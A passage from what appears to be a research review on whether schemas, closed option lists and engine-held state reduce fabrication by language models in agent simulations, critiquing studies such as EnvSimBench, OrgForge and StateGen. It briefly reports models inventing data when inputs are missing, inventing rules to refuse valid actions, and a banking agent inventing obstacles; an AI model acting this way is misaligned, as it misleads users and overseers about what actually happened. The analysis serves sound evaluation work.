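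Whether the tool reported the failure mattered even more. With the original prompt, none of the model's responses were dishonest when the tool returned an error, but 45.3% were when the tool reported success and had blacked out the value. A simulation engine can usually detect when an action has failed, so it can report the failure instead of returning an empty result that looks like success.

### Exits that models ignore or overuse

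An option to abstain helps only if the model uses it. In *PhantomFill*, GPT-5.5 always used the "unknown" option and Opus usually did, but most open-weight models ignored it. Usman repeated the test on five of them with constrained decoding, allowing "insufficient evidence" or null in every field. In about 200 trials, the models never abstained on sentiment, themes or the representative reaction. They abstained 12 times on the level of controversy, in forms whose other fields already contained inventions. The format therefore didn't cause their failure, since it allowed them to abstain in every field and they sometimes did so in one field of a form they had otherwise filled with inventions.

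Bird (2026), in *CASCADE*, found something similar in a small test of two older open-weight models, which had to translate questions about genes into tool calls. One field recorded whether to reduce or increase a gene's activity. When the question did not make this clear, both models always filled the field with a guess, so the correction Bird had written for blank fields never ran.

More capable models are not always more likely to decline to answer when given the chance. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the answers to factual questions from a search index. Two Qwen3 models declined to answer 23% of the questions when the search tool returned irrelevant passages, and 97% when it returned a message that it had found nothing reliable. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the message raised the rate only from 1.4% to 3.2%. They answered from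 memory instead, and were right on 39% of the questions.

Answering from memory has some value for questions about the real world. But a model has no memory of a simulated town, so an answer from memory there would resemble Yuriko's claim that her neighbour wrote *Wealth of Nations*. The Claude models might decline more often when the names are fictional, but this experiment did not test that. Telling the two Claude models in the system prompt to answer "unknown" when they had no evidence raised their rate of declining to 17.3%, more than any message from the search tool did.

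Exits such as "Unknown" can also lead a model to abstain from questions it could have answered. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding "Unknown" to a list of answers made models abstain on questions they would otherwise have attempted. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word had a similar effect, which suggests that some of the abstention came from having an extra option. In a simulation with many exits, many characters could therefore answer "Unknown" about facts given in their prompts.

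A program can detect this only if the output shows why a field is empty. Ferguson and colleagues score an explicit null separately from a field that the model left out. A town simulation could go further and use separate values for "nobody", "not known" and "cannot act", since each is a different claim that the program can check.

Logic checks, like closed lists, need an action that is always valid, such as waiting. *LogicGuard* (2025) describes a Minecraft agent whose rules sometimes blocked every possible action. A language model then had to modify or delete one of the rules. This ends the deadlock, but in a simulated town the deleted rule might be the one that requires a restaurant to exist before an agent can visit it.

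## Does a valid format make the content more accurate?

A schema can guarantee that a plan includes a place, a companion and an hour. The three views differ on whether the model fills in these fields more accurately than it would give the same details in a paragraph. Researchers test this by giving a model the same facts several times and changing only the format, or only whether software enforces it. Most of these experiments involve extraction, in which the model copies information from a document into fields, or reporting, in which it passes on a tool's results. Unlike a simulated character's decision about dinner, both tasks have a correct answer to check against.

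### Valid output with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on answering questions by filling in schemas. The information came from 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 scanned documents and 115 recorded meetings, all supplied as text. A program calculated the share of values that exactly matched the correct ones. An answer that broke the schema scored zero.

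Across all three sources, every model produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. GPT-5.4, for example, produced valid JSON 99.3% of the time and got 79.8% of the values right. Meeting transcripts were much harder, probably because they were about eight times as long as the Wikipedia passages. The best model got only 23.7% of the transcript values right, although most models still produced valid JSON at least 80% of the time. Singh and colleagues work for the company behind one of the 21 models, but all 21 produced valid JSON more often than correct values.

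Some of these wrong values are fabrications, but many are other kinds of errors. In one fabrication, a passage called someone a "country music artist" and the model added "American". In another, a model changed a product's target age from "15 to 35 years" to "25 to 35", a range that nobody in the meeting had mentioned. Other errors only lost information, such as shortening "ISITEK Project" to "ISITEK". The program also rejected "First of December" because the answer key had "December 1st", and marked correct list entries wrong if they were in a different order. Singh and colleagues don't count each type of error, so they don't report a fabrication rate.

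### Switching enforcement on and off

Every model in the main test had a schema in its prompt, so the gap does not show whether schemas help. Singh and colleagues also ran three models on the 115 meeting transcripts with the same prompt but with the provider's software enforcing the schema. Each cell in this table gives the figure without enforcement, then the figure with it.

| Model | Valid JSON | Correct values | Correct values ÷ valid JSON |
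|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

On a scale from 0 to 1, value accuracy changed by between −0.007 and +0.033. Most of this comes from a change in the number of valid answers, because invalid answers score zero. The last column estimates accuracy among valid answers alone, which changed by less than one percentage point for each model. Enforcement gave the two Gemini models more usable answers but hardly improved the values in them.

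GPT-5.4 produced fewer valid answers with enforcement than without it, and Singh and colleagues do not explain why. The limit of 2,048 tokens per answer may have cut some answers off.

Two other comparisons had opposite results. In *STAGE*, Ahn, Son and Yu (2026) had the small model Qwen3-4B turn reports into JSON. Constrained decoding raised the share of outputs that matched the schema by 3.1 percentage points but lowered value accuracy by 2.2 points and the share of completely correct outputs by 4.1. In theory, masking can't make an allowed answer less likely, so the loss could be due to chance, or to a grammar that blocked the model's usual spacing or field order. The constrained results also leave out 53 of the 851 schemas, which the software could not process, so the two conditions may not cover the same documents.

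*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports gains for every model on 100 short JSON tasks. Models did better when held to general JSON rules than when writing freely, and better still when held to each task's schema. Each task came with its schema and one correct output, so the gain may come largely from answers that would otherwise have had the wrong structure. Nguyen and colleagues also measured gains of about one to three points on a letter puzzle when models reasoned freely before writing constrained JSON, but that task tests reasoning more than copying facts.

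### Large schemas

Enforcement can fail completely when a schema is large or complicated. Ferguson and colleagues gave six models 35 PDF documents, first with the schema in the prompt and then with each provider's enforced mode. The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37% with enforcement. All three providers rejected the 31-field schema for résumés, although the models had produced valid output for 62% of the résumés without enforcement. No model produced valid output in either mode for company financial reports, which had a 369-field schema.

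For two of the other document types, the effect depended on the model. The table shows the share of fields that passed, with every field of an invalid output counted as a failure.

| Model | Credit agreements, prompt only → enforced | Research papers, prompt only → enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% → 83.8% | 47.9% → 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.6% → 88.5% | 5.2% → 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8% → 83.1% | 6.2% → 51.0% |
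| GPT-5 | 86.9% → 70.0% | 0% → 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% → 0% | 49.0% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% → 0% | 16.7% → 0% |

Claude scored zero on credit agreements because the documents exceeded Anthropic's PDF length limit, which is unrelated to schemas. On research papers, schema enforcement helped the GPT models, which had often returned nothing without it. The Claude models went from some correct fields to none, because with enforcement they produced valid output only for sports results.

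Ferguson and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 did worse on credit agreements because keeping to the grammar competed with its attention to the document. A simpler possible explanation is that two of its outputs were unusable. GPT-5 had averaged about 11 correct fields out of 13 across the ten agreements, so two unusable outputs would be enough to cause the whole drop of 22 correct fields.

These models are from 2025, and the providers may have raised their limits since. A plan for a simulated character has only a handful of fields, so it would probably stay within the limits, but a schema for the whole state of a town might exceed them.

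### Small models

Developers often use small models in simulations because the model has to respond for many characters at every step. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as copying a receipt or calling two tools. Between 78.6% and 100% of a model's outputs matched the schema without constrained decoding, and all of them matched with it.

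Average content accuracy also rose, from 77.1% to as much as 98.6% for the smallest Llama model. Part of this gain comes from how Chavan scored the answers. On the receipt, two models wrote prices as text, such as "4.98" with the quotation marks, where the schema required a number. Constrained decoding raised their score on this task from zero to full marks, although they had already found the right prices without it.

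The remaining errors were about meaning. One task required a web search and an email. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, called only the search tool. The schema permitted this, so the model scored 0.2 with or without the constraint. The smallest Llama model called both tools and got full marks, but its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." In a simulation, an agent could fill a required memory field with similar text. A program that checks only the format would accept it, although it would not count as a fabrication because it asserts nothing.

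Chavan concludes that constrained decoding leaves a gap in meaning that depends on model size. In the better of the two constrained conditions, Qwen3-0.6B averaged 94.3%, while the two largest models scored 100%. But one score of 0.2 and 13 perfect scores average 94.3%, so the task with the missing email accounts for the whole difference. The gap could plausibly depend on size, but 14 tasks are too few to measure that.

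### The same flights in different formats

In the 2026 workshop paper *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang compared how accurately a travel assistant reports flight search results in different formats. Hoang ran 50 searches under each of four conditions. In three of them, the model received a saved list of real flights and presented it as Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks), as a block of JSON, or through the provider's own schema feature. Field fidelity, the share of values that come through unchanged, averaged between 0.87 and 0.89 in all three. The model changed times, abbreviated names and dropped rows about equally often in each format.

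The formats differed only on the longest lists. Depending on the format, the model left out rows without any warning or the output stopped partway through. Only the provider's schema feature avoided both problems, and it took 1.5 times as long. In the fourth condition, the program sent the flights directly to the user's screen, so the model never rewrote them and every value was correct.

Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, extended the comparison to conversations in which the user keeps narrowing a flight search. In one design, the model rewrote the table of flights in a schema at every turn. In the other, the program kept the table, and the model only translated requests such as "only afternoon departures" into filter settings. The answer was completely correct in 45.7% of 339 turns with the first design and 92.3% with the second. A single missing row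 made an answer wrong under this scoring. With partial credit, the figures were 82.7% and 98.2%.

Table size made the biggest difference. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the first five rows of a table, 83% of its answers were correct, but with 100 rows only 6% were. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still correct 67% of the time at 100 rows on the one route where Hoang tested it. A simulator model that writes out the whole world state at every step does the same task. A schema would guarantee that each character has a location field, but the model could still copy the wrong location into it.

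### Wrong values and invented ones

Hoang's second study also gives the clearest evidence on when a model invents data and when it only mishandles data it already has. In 96 of 99 failed turns from tests with tables of different sizes, the model selected real flights, but the wrong ones. In a larger set of 1,306 turns, Hoang checked whether each flight number had appeared in anything the model received. The model invented a whole table only when the real one was missing, for example because the search had not run.

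In one such conversation, the model answered a request about prices in loyalty points by inventing a plausible table of flights that matched the schema. It then filtered these flights for five more turns. Hoang later fixed the prompt, which had encouraged such answers, but the model still made up short tables when it had no data. When the program kept the records, the same failed search produced an empty table.

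In Usman's customer-call trials, accuracy also depended on the facts supplied. GPT-5.5 made up a sentiment every time the transcript was missing. With the same schema and the transcript in the prompt, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models each filled in every required field correctly in all 20 trials.

Invented facts also seem to be rare in ordinary extraction. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) cites two audits of extraction errors. In one, text that did not appear in the source made up at most 4.3% of GPT-4's errors. In the other, on reports about computer security threats, 1.2% of the wrongly extracted items had no support in the report. About two thirds were real names or terms from the wrong context. In studies that report only the share of correct values, the errors are therefore mostly misplaced or damaged facts.

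For a simulation, the difference is smaller than it looks from these numbers. If Sophie never agreed to come, her name in the companion field is a fabrication in the town, even though an extraction audit would class it as a real name from the wrong context.

### Words and numbers that act as instructions

The wording of a schema also influences the values, because the model reads each field name just before it writes the answer, so the name acts like a short instruction. In the experiment with the field name "steps", Le put the instruction to reason step by step in the prompt's description of the schema, in the field name that the software enforced, in both, or in neither. Changing only the enforced name raised accuracy on school mathematics for five of seven models and lowered it for two.

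Llama-3.2-3B solved 60.5% of the problems with the neutral field name, 48.5% with the instruction only in the enforced name, and 68.5% with the instruction in both the prompt and the name. In the lowest-scoring condition, the prompt described a field called "steps" but the software forced a different name, and this mismatch may have caused some of the errors. On harder problems, most of the effects were too uncertain to interpret. Le tested only mathematics, so the results don't show how strongly field names affect copied facts. In a simulated town, a field called "companion who agreed" might lead a model to find an agreement in its prompt or to invent one.

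Setting a minimum number of items in a schema can also lead models to write lists that are too long. Barali and Paudel gave eight open-weight models 558 real documents and asked for lists, such as the requests in an email. On documents with fewer items than the requested number, 34.5% of the lists were too long when the schema set no minimum. This rose to 55.4% when the schema in the prompt stated a minimum that nothing enforced, and to 90.1% when software enforced the same minimum.

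One email contained a single request, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, a sentence explaining it, and "Thanks, Alan". Most of the padding likewise came from the document, and about half of the added entries would pass a check that searches the source for each entry. If a guest list required at least three names, a model could similarly add real residents whom nobody had invited, and they would all pass entity matching.

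Telling the models that fewer items were fine stopped them, on average, from lengthening their lists, but they then missed more of the true items. Sending the validation error back to the model increased padding, from 10.0% to 69.0% for Qwen3.5-9B. A simulation program that rejects a short guest list and asks again could therefore cause the model to invent guests, even if the first answer was correct.

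### From documents to simulated towns

How far these results apply to a simulation depends on what a field is for. Some fields only repeat facts from the prompt, such as a character's bank balance or the place where Sophie agreed to meet. Filling them is close to extraction, and the evidence suggests that enforcing a schema makes the copied value little or no more accurate. The exact error rates apply less well, because the meeting transcripts averaged about 7,400 tokens, several times the length of the planning prompt in the marketing town.

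Other fields record a choice, such as where to eat. No choice is correct in advance, so value accuracy doesn't apply to these fields. A closed list still keeps the imaginary bistro out of the field, whatever the extraction studies found. Most of those studies used number and free-text fields, and none compared a free-text field with a closed list rebuilt from the world state. Their results are therefore evidence against the idea that JSON makes a model more truthful, but they hardly test the strongest case for schemas.

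Writing dialogue and describing events are even less like extraction. A simulated shopkeeper has to say something new, and no source text contains the right sentence. The studies of copied values do not show whether the shopkeeper invents fewer facts when the speech goes into a JSON field.

Errors also last longer in a simulation than in an extraction test, which scores each answer separately. In Hoang's conversations, the model that rewrote the table failed in 71.9% of turns that followed a failure and 31.4% of turns that followed a correct answer. Some of this difference may arise because a long table is difficult at every turn. But Hoang also traced individual values and found that up to 30% of the traceable failures repeated an earlier error. In one conversation, the model copied only 55 of 74 flights. When it was next asked for the afternoon departures, it returned 45 flights instead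 of 11. Even a small effect of the format on each step might therefore grow over a run.

### Experiments nobody has done

No published study appears to have run the same agent simulation with and without a schema and counted the fabrications. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) has the closest setting, with a language model simulating the apps that the agents used. The agents sent requests as either JSON calls or Python code. Simulation failures accounted for 9.06% of the discarded JSON runs and 28.30% of the discarded Python runs.

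These figures are shares of the discarded runs, not of all runs, so they do not show that JSON caused fewer failures. An agent could also carry out a whole procedure in one step of Python, but could make only one call in a JSON step. As a result, 25.76% of the discarded JSON runs had exceeded the step limit, compared with 0.02% of the discarded Python runs, and this alone makes the other JSON shares smaller. Leaving those runs out raises the JSON figure only to about 12%, but the difference in what agents could do in one step remains.

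*FlowMind* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how enforced JSON affects agents that use tools over many steps. It measured whether the agents completed the task and produced a working procedure, but not how often they invented facts.

Other multi-step experiments changed something other than the output format, so they don't test whether format affects accuracy. *E2SIM* (2026) simulated ten people's daily lives for 14 days, with and without random outcomes, outside events or new goals. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) removed facts from the scenarios behind simulated tools, and the tools' hallucinations increased substantially. *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent and Intra-Family Non-Monotonic on BFCL Multi-Turn* changed the error message that agents received when they called a tool that didn't exist. With a structured message, invented tool names in a group of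 Qwen3 models fell from 14 in 973 cases to none in 945, and listing the real tools in the message was unnecessary. The last two results suggest that the information a model receives can greatly affect how often it invents things.

The marketing town would suit the missing experiment. Its characters could plan their days in free text, in JSON that is requested but not enforced, and in JSON with a closed list of places, with the same ten locations in the prompt each time. Without such a comparison, it is unknown whether the schema would reduce total fabrications or only those in the target field, and whether any difference would last beyond the first few days.

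## Do an explicit state and explicit rules stop invention?

A valid format does little to make values correct, and in the extraction studies the facts a model received mattered more than the format. The second point of dispute is whether invention stops once a developer writes down the simulation's whole state and the rules for changing it. Two designs fit that description. In one, the model sees the state and the rules and must work out the result itself. In the other, called engine-held facts, ordinary code works out the result, and the model only proposes actions or describes what happened.

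Suppose a character with 25 credits buys a meal for 10. If the model works out the result, its prompt contains the balance, the price and the rule that a purchase reduces the buyer's balance. The model can write the new balance as 15, leave it at 25, or refuse the sale because the diner "does not take cards". If code works out the result, the program records 15 whatever the model writes, but the model can still have the waiter say the meal costs 12.

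### A simulator model with the full state

*EnvSimBench* tests the first design. Liu and colleagues took 400 single steps from 167 simulated software environments, such as systems for managing funds or checking one-time passwords. Each environment is a working Python program, so running it gives the correct result. For each step, a model received the full state *s*, the agent's tool call, and the code that carries out the call. It had to return the reply the agent would see, *ô*, and a list of fields to add, change or delete.

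A program scored each answer in two ways, both pass or fail:

- **Feedback Match** (reply accuracy): *ô* = *o*, meaning that the model's reply is identical to the real program's reply, character for character.
- **Config Match** (state accuracy): applying the model's list of changes to *s* gives exactly the real program's new state, *s*′.

In 100 of the samples, the state should stay the same because the action fails or only looks something up. In the other 300, 1 to 12 fields should change. The main test used seven models with reasoning modes off.

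| Model | State accuracy, nothing should change | State accuracy, something should change | Reply accuracy, something should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 17.3% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 10.0% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100% | 22.7% | 72.7% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 21.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 22.7% | 75.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 22.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 23.0% | 64.3% |

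The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because a program that always returned an empty list of changes would score 100% there. Many of the models did return an empty list when five or more fields should have changed.

Accuracy depended heavily on the number of changes. Liu and colleagues later built a larger set with 100 samples for each number of changes from zero to 12. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models on both sets.

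| Fields that should change | State accuracy, original set | State accuracy, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7 | 6–50% | 6–24% |

Liu and colleagues call the drop at three or more changes a "state-change cliff". Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because one wrong field fails the whole answer. In the larger set, the models averaged 67.6% with one change. At that rate, if the changes were independent, they would get all five right in a five-change update 14% of the time. They averaged 4% on those updates, so something besides the scoring made the larger updates harder.

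The partial recovery at seven changes comes from repetitive updates. For example, one action blocked a property's calendar from 1 to 10 May, which added ten nearly identical entries, and six models got it right. The number of changed fields is therefore only a rough guide to difficulty. Buying a meal in the marketing town might change only five things (the buyer's money, energy and memories, the shop's sales and the stock of a dish), but each needs its own calculation.

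### Invented rules and invented records

Many of the wrong answers left out a field that should have changed, which is not fabrication. Others contained invented details much like the bistro.

One action added three wildlife sightings to a database, and the real program accepted them. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected all three as duplicates recorded within one minute, although they were more than 11 days apart. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them because they judged latitudes such as 38.75 to be invalid, although 38.75 is valid. The code in the prompt contained neither rule. Claude and MiniMax accepted the sightings but stored them with the wrong observers and times.

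In another sample, the agent asked for an analysis of one Japanese share, Toyota. DeepSeek updated Toyota's record correctly, but then reported that it had analysed two shares and added a full set of figures for Sony, which nobody had mentioned. In a third, the agent tried to mark a task as finished. The state in the prompt listed the task as "in progress", but DeepSeek refused on the grounds that it was "already completed". Gemini refused because of an unmet dependency, and MiniMax because it could not find the task.

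The banking agent invented obstacles when its prompt ruled out most honest answers. Here the correct answer was available, and no customer was pressing for an explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models followed what such systems usually do. Real databases often reject duplicates, and real task lists often don't allow a task to be closed twice. A simulator model could likewise turn a character away from the Local Diner for not having a reservation, because many restaurants require one.

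These cases show that models can invent rules and records even when given the full state and code. They are single examples, though, and state accuracy doesn't separate inventions from omissions, so a score of 20% doesn't mean a fabrication rate of 80%.

### Correct replies and wrong records

An agent can detect some of these errors from the reply, for example when the simulated database refuses a valid sighting. But it gets no warning when the reply is correct and the state is wrong. For DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4, between 50% and 64% of the state errors on samples with three or more changes came with a perfectly correct reply.

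In a simulated town, a buyer would read "Payment received" while the record still showed the old balance. The next prompt would present that balance as a fact, so a later model could follow every rule and still reach a false result. A researcher who read only the dialogue would not notice the error.

Claude's and MiniMax's replies, by contrast, matched less often than their states. Both models often returned only a message such as "Security not found", without the structured record that should have contained it. Constrained decoding could fix this error. Switching on reasoning raised Claude's reply accuracy on state-changing samples from 12.0% to 60.7%, but its state accuracy only from 17.3% to 19.7%. Better-formed replies would therefore make the remaining errors harder to notice.

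### Unknowable times and a missing comparison

Some samples have answers that a model can't work out. Checking a one-time password changes five fields, one of which records the time of the check. The program reads that time from the computer's clock when it runs, and the prompt doesn't contain it. Qwen3.5 got the other four fields right and recognized that the time would change too, but it failed the sample because it gave the wrong time. The task marked as finished also needed a completion time, so a model that had accepted the request would probably have failed too.

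State accuracy therefore understates how well models follow rules, especially on samples with several changes. In a simulation, code can easily fix this by filling in the time. But then code supplies that fact instead of the model, which is what defenders of engine-held facts recommend for every fact.

Reasoning made little difference. With reasoning on, the seven models scored between 19.0% and 24.7% on samples where something should change, compared with 10.0% to 23.0% without it. DeepSeek improved the most, from 10.0% to 19.0%, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 22.7%. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

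Training on the task helped with smaller updates. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters, which reached 45.3% state accuracy over all 400 samples, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven larger models. The trained model scored 80% on updates with one change but 2% on updates with five.

Liu and colleagues also claim that supplying the state and the code substantially reduces hallucination. The benchmark can't test this claim because every model received both. A fair test would run the same models on the same steps twice, first with only the conversation so far and then with the state added. Their other evidence comes from a system that builds practice environments, where replacing the large models with the small trained one raised the number of usable environments from 191 to 204. That comparison changes the model but not the information it receives, and Liu and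 colleagues acknowledge that the test for usable environments overlapped with the training data.

### Copying, calculating and guessing

Other studies of simulator models reach quite different results because their tasks make different demands. *State-Inference-Based Prompting for Natural Language Trading with Game NPCs* (2025) describes a shopkeeper in a game who haggles with the player. Across 100 dialogues in each of six set-ups, the model never invented an item's attributes or the name of a stage in the trade. It had only eight stages to choose from, and the prompt listed each item's name, quantity and price. The model mostly had to choose from a short list and copy, whereas the models in *EnvSimBench* had to calculate what code would do.

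*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) found that accuracy in text adventures never exceeded 59.9% when an action changed the game in a non-trivial way. The games and scoring differ from those in *EnvSimBench*, so comparing the two results doesn't show whether models have improved.

A simulator model may also have to guess what other people will do, which the rules don't specify. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested this in Diplomacy, a board game in which all players move at the same time. An agent played once in the real game engine and once in a game simulated by a language model. When the researchers replayed the orders from the simulated game in the real engine, those orders succeeded far less often than orders planned in the real engine. The language model had not captured how the opponents would play.

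The results were much better when the model was given everyone's moves. The agent then chose among ten possible moves by having a model predict the board after each one. A small model trained on 320,000 examples did this almost as well as the engine. This suggests that an agent simulation should collect all the characters' actions before asking for the result. If a simulator model has to predict whether Sophie will turn up at the diner, it may invent a decision that another model is about to make.

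### Records kept by a second model

Writing code for every tool in a simulation takes a lot of work, so some developers have a language model keep the state. A team at PayPal tried this in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*. Simulated customers ask an agent for help with shopping or payments, and the agent calls simulated tools. Each scenario lists the system's starting facts, such as an account balance of $450. After every tool call, a model called the state tracker reads the whole history and writes out the current state. The simulated tools then use that state to generate their responses.

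The team counted a tool hallucination when a simulated tool gave information that neither the scenario's facts nor the agent's request supported. With GPT-5 as the tracker, this happened in 1.33% of conversations (± 0.53). With the weaker GPT-4o and everything else unchanged, it happened in 3.61% (± 0.88). Over 51 test scenarios with ten runs each, those rates amount to about seven and 18 conversations. The gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

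This comparison is cleaner than most in the field because only the tracker changed. It shows that a better record leads to fewer inventions, but it can't show how much having a record helped, because both arms had a tracker. As the researchers deleted scenario facts that the simulated customers relied on, the customers invented more, as the simulated tools did.

The low rates come from a model judge. The judge and two human experts all agreed about tool hallucination in 94.7% of 50 conversations. But at a rate of 1.33%, fewer than one of those 50 conversations would contain a tool hallucination on average, so a judge that never flagged anything could have agreed with the experts about as often. The definition of tool hallucination also misses some inventions. If an agent asks for a table at an imaginary bistro and the tool confirms the booking, the bistro's name doesn't count as a hallucination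 because it was in the request.

People also checked 50 of the tracker's states directly and found that 92% were correct. That is good for a model that works from a conversation, but too low for a bank's database. The tracker rereads the whole history each time instead of updating its last answer, so it has a chance to recover from a mistake.

*State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGen, a related PayPal system that generates practice conversations for training agents. Its state manager, also a language model, follows a "backend-is-truth" invariant. The state may contain only facts that were there at the start or that a tool call with write permission created. This rule would exclude exactly what counts as fabrication in a simulation.

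Khedar and colleagues write that the design eliminates the most common tool hallucinations "by construction", but only the state manager's prompt enforces the rule. At each step, the simulated tool answers first, and the state manager then updates the state from that answer:

*r*ₜ = tool model(instructions, *S*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ)

*S*ₜ = state model(*S*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ is the agent's tool call, *r*ₜ the tool's answer and *S*ₜ the new state. If the answer mentions a refund that never happened, the record stays accurate only if the state model detects the error and follows its instructions. Khedar and colleagues set the model's temperature to zero, which makes its output more repeatable but not more correct. They acknowledge in their limitations section that the model is "still an LLM, not a database".

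Their main result is an average score of 9.66 out of 10 for tool-call hallucination over 49,331 conversations, where higher means less hallucination. A model judge gave the scores, and nobody has compared them with human ratings. The same system scored 8.62 on 12,224 conversations with a customer-service assistant and 7.93 on 3,143 more that used new scenarios. They did not run any set of conversations without the state manager.

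The judge also scored whether the agent had invented tool calls, parameters or results, whereas the state manager is meant to stop the simulated tools from inventing facts. An agent that accurately repeats a refund invented by a tool could score 10. The judge saw the conversation and the expected final state, but not the running record that would have shown the refund was invented. StateGen may work well, but its score of 9.66 is not evidence that its rule stops the tools from inventing facts.

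### A company in which code writes the events

*OrgForge* uses the second design. Jeffrey Flynt, an independent researcher, built it to produce the emails, chat messages, support tickets and reports of an imaginary software company, along with a reliable record of what they describe. A 60-day run with 41 employees produced 16,792 events and 4,788 documents.

Each simulated day starts with language models that plan for the departments. They read the state and the event log and propose events in JSON, but they can't write to either. A validator then makes five checks:

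1. Everyone involved must appear in the organisation chart or the list of outside contacts.
2. An unfamiliar type of event must name a known type of document that it will produce.
3. The event must suit the state of the company, so nobody celebrates while system health is below 40 out of 100.
4. Enough time must have passed since earlier events.
5. An event to raise morale can take place only if morale is at or below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

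Code carries out the accepted events and logs each one with its time, participants and facts. A language model writes the document only after the events are logged. Its prompt contains the relevant facts, such as a ticket's number, title and status. The program stores the finished text separately from the log.

In one example, a database fault takes a service down for 62.3 hours, and a customer, Acme, receives a credit. Under the contract, the credit is 2% of Acme's $5,000 monthly fee for each calendar day the outage touches after the first. This outage touches three days, so the credit is $5,000 × 0.02 × 2 = $200. A model may put the wrong amount in an email to Acme, but code calculates the invoice from the log.

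Code also decides when a customer writes in. It checks a list of conditions, such as an outage in a component the customer uses. If none applies, the customer sends no email. A program can therefore use the log to prove that something did not happen. In a simulated town with a log like this, a program could refute a false claim such as "Sophie called me yesterday" as easily as it could confirm a real call.

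The validator's checks would catch only some inventions. They would stop a planner from inviting an invented colleague to a meeting, but as Flynt describes them, they would allow a party for a contract that nobody had signed, as long as the guests exist, the systems are healthy and the last party was long enough ago. To catch that, the validator would need a rule that checks the log for the signed contract.

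### How much of OrgForge's lead comes from the engine

Flynt measured how well the documents match the record with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = 0.35 × *s*ₑₙₜ + 0.45 × *s*ₙₗᵢ + 0.20 × *s*ₙᵤₘ

The first term, *s*ₑₙₜ, is the share of the recorded people and identifiers that the document mentions. The second is a small language model's estimate of whether the text implies the recorded facts. The third measures whether the numbers agree to within 15%, so a document that gave the 62.3-hour outage as 70 hours would still pass.

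Flynt compared OrgForge's documents for ten incidents with documents produced by two simpler methods. In the chained method, a model wrote five documents in sequence, each from a short brief about the incident and all the earlier documents. In the parallel method, it wrote each of the five from the brief alone.

| | OrgForge | Chained | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the prompt | Recorded facts for each document | Brief and earlier documents | Brief |
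| Reference for fidelity | Event that opened the incident | Brief | Brief |
| Documents per incident | 19.5 on average | 5 | 5 |
| Fidelity | 0.996 | 0.540 | 0.532 |
| Entity agreement | 0.992 | 0.850 | 0.647 |

The gap in fidelity is about 0.46, far larger than the uncertainty in any of the scores. But the first three rows show that OrgForge's documents differed from the others in almost everything that could affect fidelity. The models received different facts, and the program compared their documents with different references. Flynt argues that OrgForge was at a disadvantage because 20 documents are harder to keep consistent than five. That is a fair point about agreement between documents, but it doesn't apply to fidelity, which is scored by comparing each document with a fixed reference.

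Fidelity is also a poor measure of invention, because all three terms check whether the recorded facts made it into the text. A report that mentions three of four recorded names and gets everything else right has a fidelity of 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.91. If the model adds an engineer who doesn't exist, the score need not change. A document that leaves out half the brief scores badly even if every word of it is true, so the low scores of the two simpler methods could come from omissions as much as from inventions.

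Entity agreement comes closer to measuring fabrication. For OrgForge, Flynt defines it as the share of people, components and ticket numbers mentioned in the documents that also appear in the record. OrgForge's score of 0.992 would then mean that about 0.8% of these mentions referred to things not in the record. For the other two methods, the score instead measures the overlap between the names in each pair of documents. Elsewhere in the paper, Flynt describes OrgForge's score as a comparison between pairs too, so the 0.8% is uncertain.

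Flynt credits the gap in fidelity to "structured fact injection", meaning the facts that the program puts into each prompt. That is probably right, but it supports good prompts rather than a validator. The study has no arm in which a model receives the same recorded facts for each document without an engine. Such a model might do just as well on a single incident. The engine's advantage should grow over a long run, when somebody has to work out which facts are still true on day 40, but the study didn't test this because it scored ten incidents separately.

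The scene-writing experiment by Cudlenco and colleagues compares the two designs more directly. Its results clearly favour code, but the models also received different feedback under the two designs.

### An invention that every document repeats

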